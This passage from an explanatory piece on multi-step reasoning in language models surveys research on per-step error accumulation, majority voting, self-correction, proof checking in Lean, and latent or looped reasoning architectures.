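Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on MD5, a task whose steps have to be done in order. MD5 is an algorithm that scrambles a message into a 128-bit code in 64 rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one. The model had to compute the code through 196 calls to simple tools, carrying four large numbers from round to round. If each call were 99% accurate and no errors were corrected, about 14% of runs would succeed. On one provider's servers, the code was exactly right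 in 21 (62%) of the 34 runs that produced one.

Another 71 runs on those servers never produced a code, because the model looped or stopped early, or the researchers aborted a test run. Counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, which still corresponds to 99.2% accuracy per call. The failures were also spread unevenly. In seven long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which it never did in a successful run.

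The model also depended on access to its earlier reasoning. When Pai and Xian removed that reasoning from the context, the success rate collapsed. Moving the same words into the visible part of the model's messages didn't help, and the model still usually failed within the first 24 calls. The written state evidently has to be where the model was trained to use it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also points out that the rounds in the MD5 runs were counted only implicitly and the count was sometimes lost, while in the paper's own experiments the model wrote out a counter and did not lose count.

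### One step per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built a system that treats every step as a separate task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model produced one move and the resulting position, and the next call started from that position.

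The system repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million per step, so a run of this length would succeed only a third of the time. A lead of four raises the success rate to 99%. The system also discarded replies with warning signs, such as a wrong format, and completed the puzzle without error.

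Voting fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places on a one-row board. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate near zero on most moves, but in a few positions it was wrong more than half the time and tended to repeat the same mistake. With p = 0.4 and a lead of four, the formula gives the right move only a 16% chance of winning. Different models had trouble with different positions.

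Isolating every step also kept the model from discovering a mistake through its consequences. When votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's method has the model continue for eight moves and combines the votes from overlapping continuations. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a reason to revise it. With this method, o4-mini solved boards with up to 13 pieces per side (195 moves), compared with 11 (143 moves) when every step was separate. The board position contains everything needed to choose the next move, so a model with a perfect rule for single steps would not need to look ahead. These models had learned an imperfect rule, and looking ahead partly made up for it.

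### Whether models notice their mistakes

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after its own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake)

On average, 14 open models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to recover from a mistake in their own reply than from the same mistake in a user's message. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80% of the mistakes in a user's message recovers from only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply.

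Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of these mistakes but usually didn't begin a correction on their own. Tsui traces this to training data. Typical fine-tuning examples contain no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while those written by reasoning models contain dozens. Fine-tuning on 5,306 traces with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. This fits the content reading if correction is another kind of step that models learn from texts containing it.

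Many of the mistakes in this test were artificial, and some were as obvious as 1 + 1 = 3. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The word "Wait" was also unusually likely to help in this test, because it always came right after a mistake. In the AIME experiments on the effects of reinforcement learning, forcing a model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions lowered its accuracy.

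Other studies also find that models can correct their own reasoning but do so unreliably. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports some self-correction in every model it tested, with or without reasoning training. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) finds that four open models struggled mainly to notice errors during the trace. They also had difficulty repairing errors, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when given the error's location.

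### What a proof checker adds

Where correctness has an exact definition, an external checker can detect errors in place of the model. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the checker can test only the finished result, the model needs about 23,000 complete attempts on average to get a correct one. If the checker can test every step and the model retries the ones that fail, the model needs about 1,010 single steps on average. The number of steps needed then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially.

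The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how long a chain of checked reasoning can be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel uses basic axioms to check that the logic has no gaps. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected error, the chance that the whole proof had none would be about 4 in 100 million.

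The proof is correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day using several independent checkers. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, all 175,187 modules of the code compile, and the five central theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. With a checker like this, a model's error rate affects how many attempts a proof takes but not whether the accepted proof is valid. Checking proofs this way answers LeCun's objection without the redesign he called for, since the model still generates one token at a time.

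A checker can establish that a step is valid but not that it helps reach the conclusion, so choosing steps remains as hard as before. The communities also had to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Legal arguments and business plans have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so the estimates for unchecked chains still apply to them.

### When more steps help and when they hurt

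A simple inequality gives the step view's prediction about when to reason. If a direct answer is right with probability d, and a solution takes n steps with an unrepaired error rate of u per step, writing the steps helps when

(1 − u)ⁿ > d

With u = 0.01, a model that answers directly with 10% accuracy does better by writing out a solution of up to 229 steps. If its direct accuracy is 90%, writing out more than ten steps makes it less accurate. The inequality counts every unrepaired error as a wrong answer, which is slightly too strict.

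The theory by Zhang and colleagues that divided the error in 7 × 26 into two parts adds the condition that the intermediate questions must be more like those in the training data than the original question is. The theory also puts no general limit on the harm. A model that is close to the truth on each question can still end up arbitrarily far from the right answer if small differences in one answer can greatly change what follows.

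In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured where in a trace progress occurs. They defined "potential" as the probability of reaching the correct answer from a given point, and estimated it from 128 sampled continuations. Potential is the correct answer's share of the prefix answer distribution.

Among traces that end correctly, the potential rises on average with each token. This follows from selecting the successful traces. In the puzzle about B, if 12 is correct, the potential starts at 0.69, and among successful traces it averages 0.84 once the model has written B. Individual traces are far less regular. For successful traces on the AIME 2024 competition problems, Bachmann and colleagues report how common each pattern was:

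| Model | Steady rise | Late jump from near zero | Sharp rise | Sharp drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 0% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 10% | 55% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 5% | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 6% | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 14% | 62% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 20% | 40% | 5% |

Some of the sharp rises follow a difficult idea. For example, one competition problem becomes easy for anyone who sees that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)². Others occur at calculations that look trivial to a person. In almost all of the late jumps, the model guessed the right number without support from its reasoning. Removing these guesses greatly lowered the two Qwen2.5 models' pass@k scores on AIME 2025. Comparing models by their success within many attempts can therefore overstate what they can work out.

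A model can often use a reasoning step that it couldn't have found itself. When given as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's trace, weaker models could solve problems they couldn't solve before. They had learned how to continue from the important step but rarely produced it themselves.

Bachmann and colleagues write that reasoning models go off on tangents more often than other models. They connect this with overthinking, in which a model drops a correct answer and pursues a flawed alternative. Their figures support the comparison only among the Qwen models. Llama 3.1 70B had no reasoning training, but sharp drops appeared in its traces more than twice as often as in Qwen3-32B's.

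Overthinking, where more reasoning lowers accuracy, can happen simply because checks sometimes make right answers wrong. Suppose each additional check corrects a wrong answer 20% of the time and makes a right answer wrong 2% of the time. On questions where the model is right half the time, one check raises its accuracy to 59%. On questions where it is right 95% of the time, the same check lowers its accuracy to 94.1%. With repeated checks, both figures move towards 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02), or 91%, as in the chain with repairs.

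A model ends its reasoning trace through next-token prediction, so it has to learn when to stop. A reward for correct final answers does little to teach this, because extra tokens don't lower the reward unless they make the answer wrong. This may be one reason so much of a trace can come after the answer has stopped changing.

### Steps that are not text

A written step helps because its result goes back into the network's first layer, but that result doesn't have to be a word. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while a network's internal state at one position consists of thousands of numbers. Choosing a token also commits the model to one option when several are still plausible.

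In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. After several such passes, it returns to ordinary text. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) cites later theoretical work on this kind of reasoning, in which one state can represent several possibilities at once. That work showed gains on problems such as finding which points in a graph are reachable from a given one, where a written trace would have to explore the branches one after another.

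Looped models, which reportedly include GPT-6 Astra, instead reuse the same layers several times for each token. Each pass revises the existing states without adding positions to the text, and the model uses as much computation as a deeper network. Looping may partly explain why Astra chains lookups so much better than GPT-5.5 without written reasoning. A fixed number of loops only amounts to more layers, so the TC⁰ limit still applies. Escaping it requires the number of loops to grow with the size of the problem.

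Hidden steps can go wrong just as written ones can. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) randomly corrupted parts of a model's internal state during training, so that the model had to learn to detect and correct wrong values before continuing. Written steps have an advantage here because a model with a slightly inaccurate internal state can still write exactly the digit 6, and the next step then starts from the correct digit.

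Noci and colleagues developed a third method, latent lookahead. At selected positions, the network feeds its internal state back in several times before it writes the next token. During training, the first of these states must predict the next token, the second the token after that, and so on. Each state can use information from those before and after it, so predictions of later tokens can change the prediction of the next one. For example, the first blank in a small Sudoku might allow either 1 or 3. If a later blank can only be 3, and the two can't be equal, the first must be 1.

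| Task | Ordinary training | Extra tokens without content | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Logic questions (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

On the full-size Sudoku, extra positions alone made no difference, so the gain must come from feeding the hidden states back or from training them to predict later tokens. That training also blocks the shortcut that made the path-star task hard to learn, because the hidden states have to predict later tokens without seeing the correct ones in between. The improvement on mazes was small, and all four tasks are narrow puzzles.

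The content reading still holds for these designs, since the network still applies a learned rule to a state repeatedly. The objective reading no longer fits latent lookahead, which trains on several future tokens at once. The computation reading becomes less plausible as the number of hidden steps grows, because the model could finish a calculation before writing any of it down. People who read traces to understand a model would then see only the steps it turned into text, and would need probes and similar tools for the rest.
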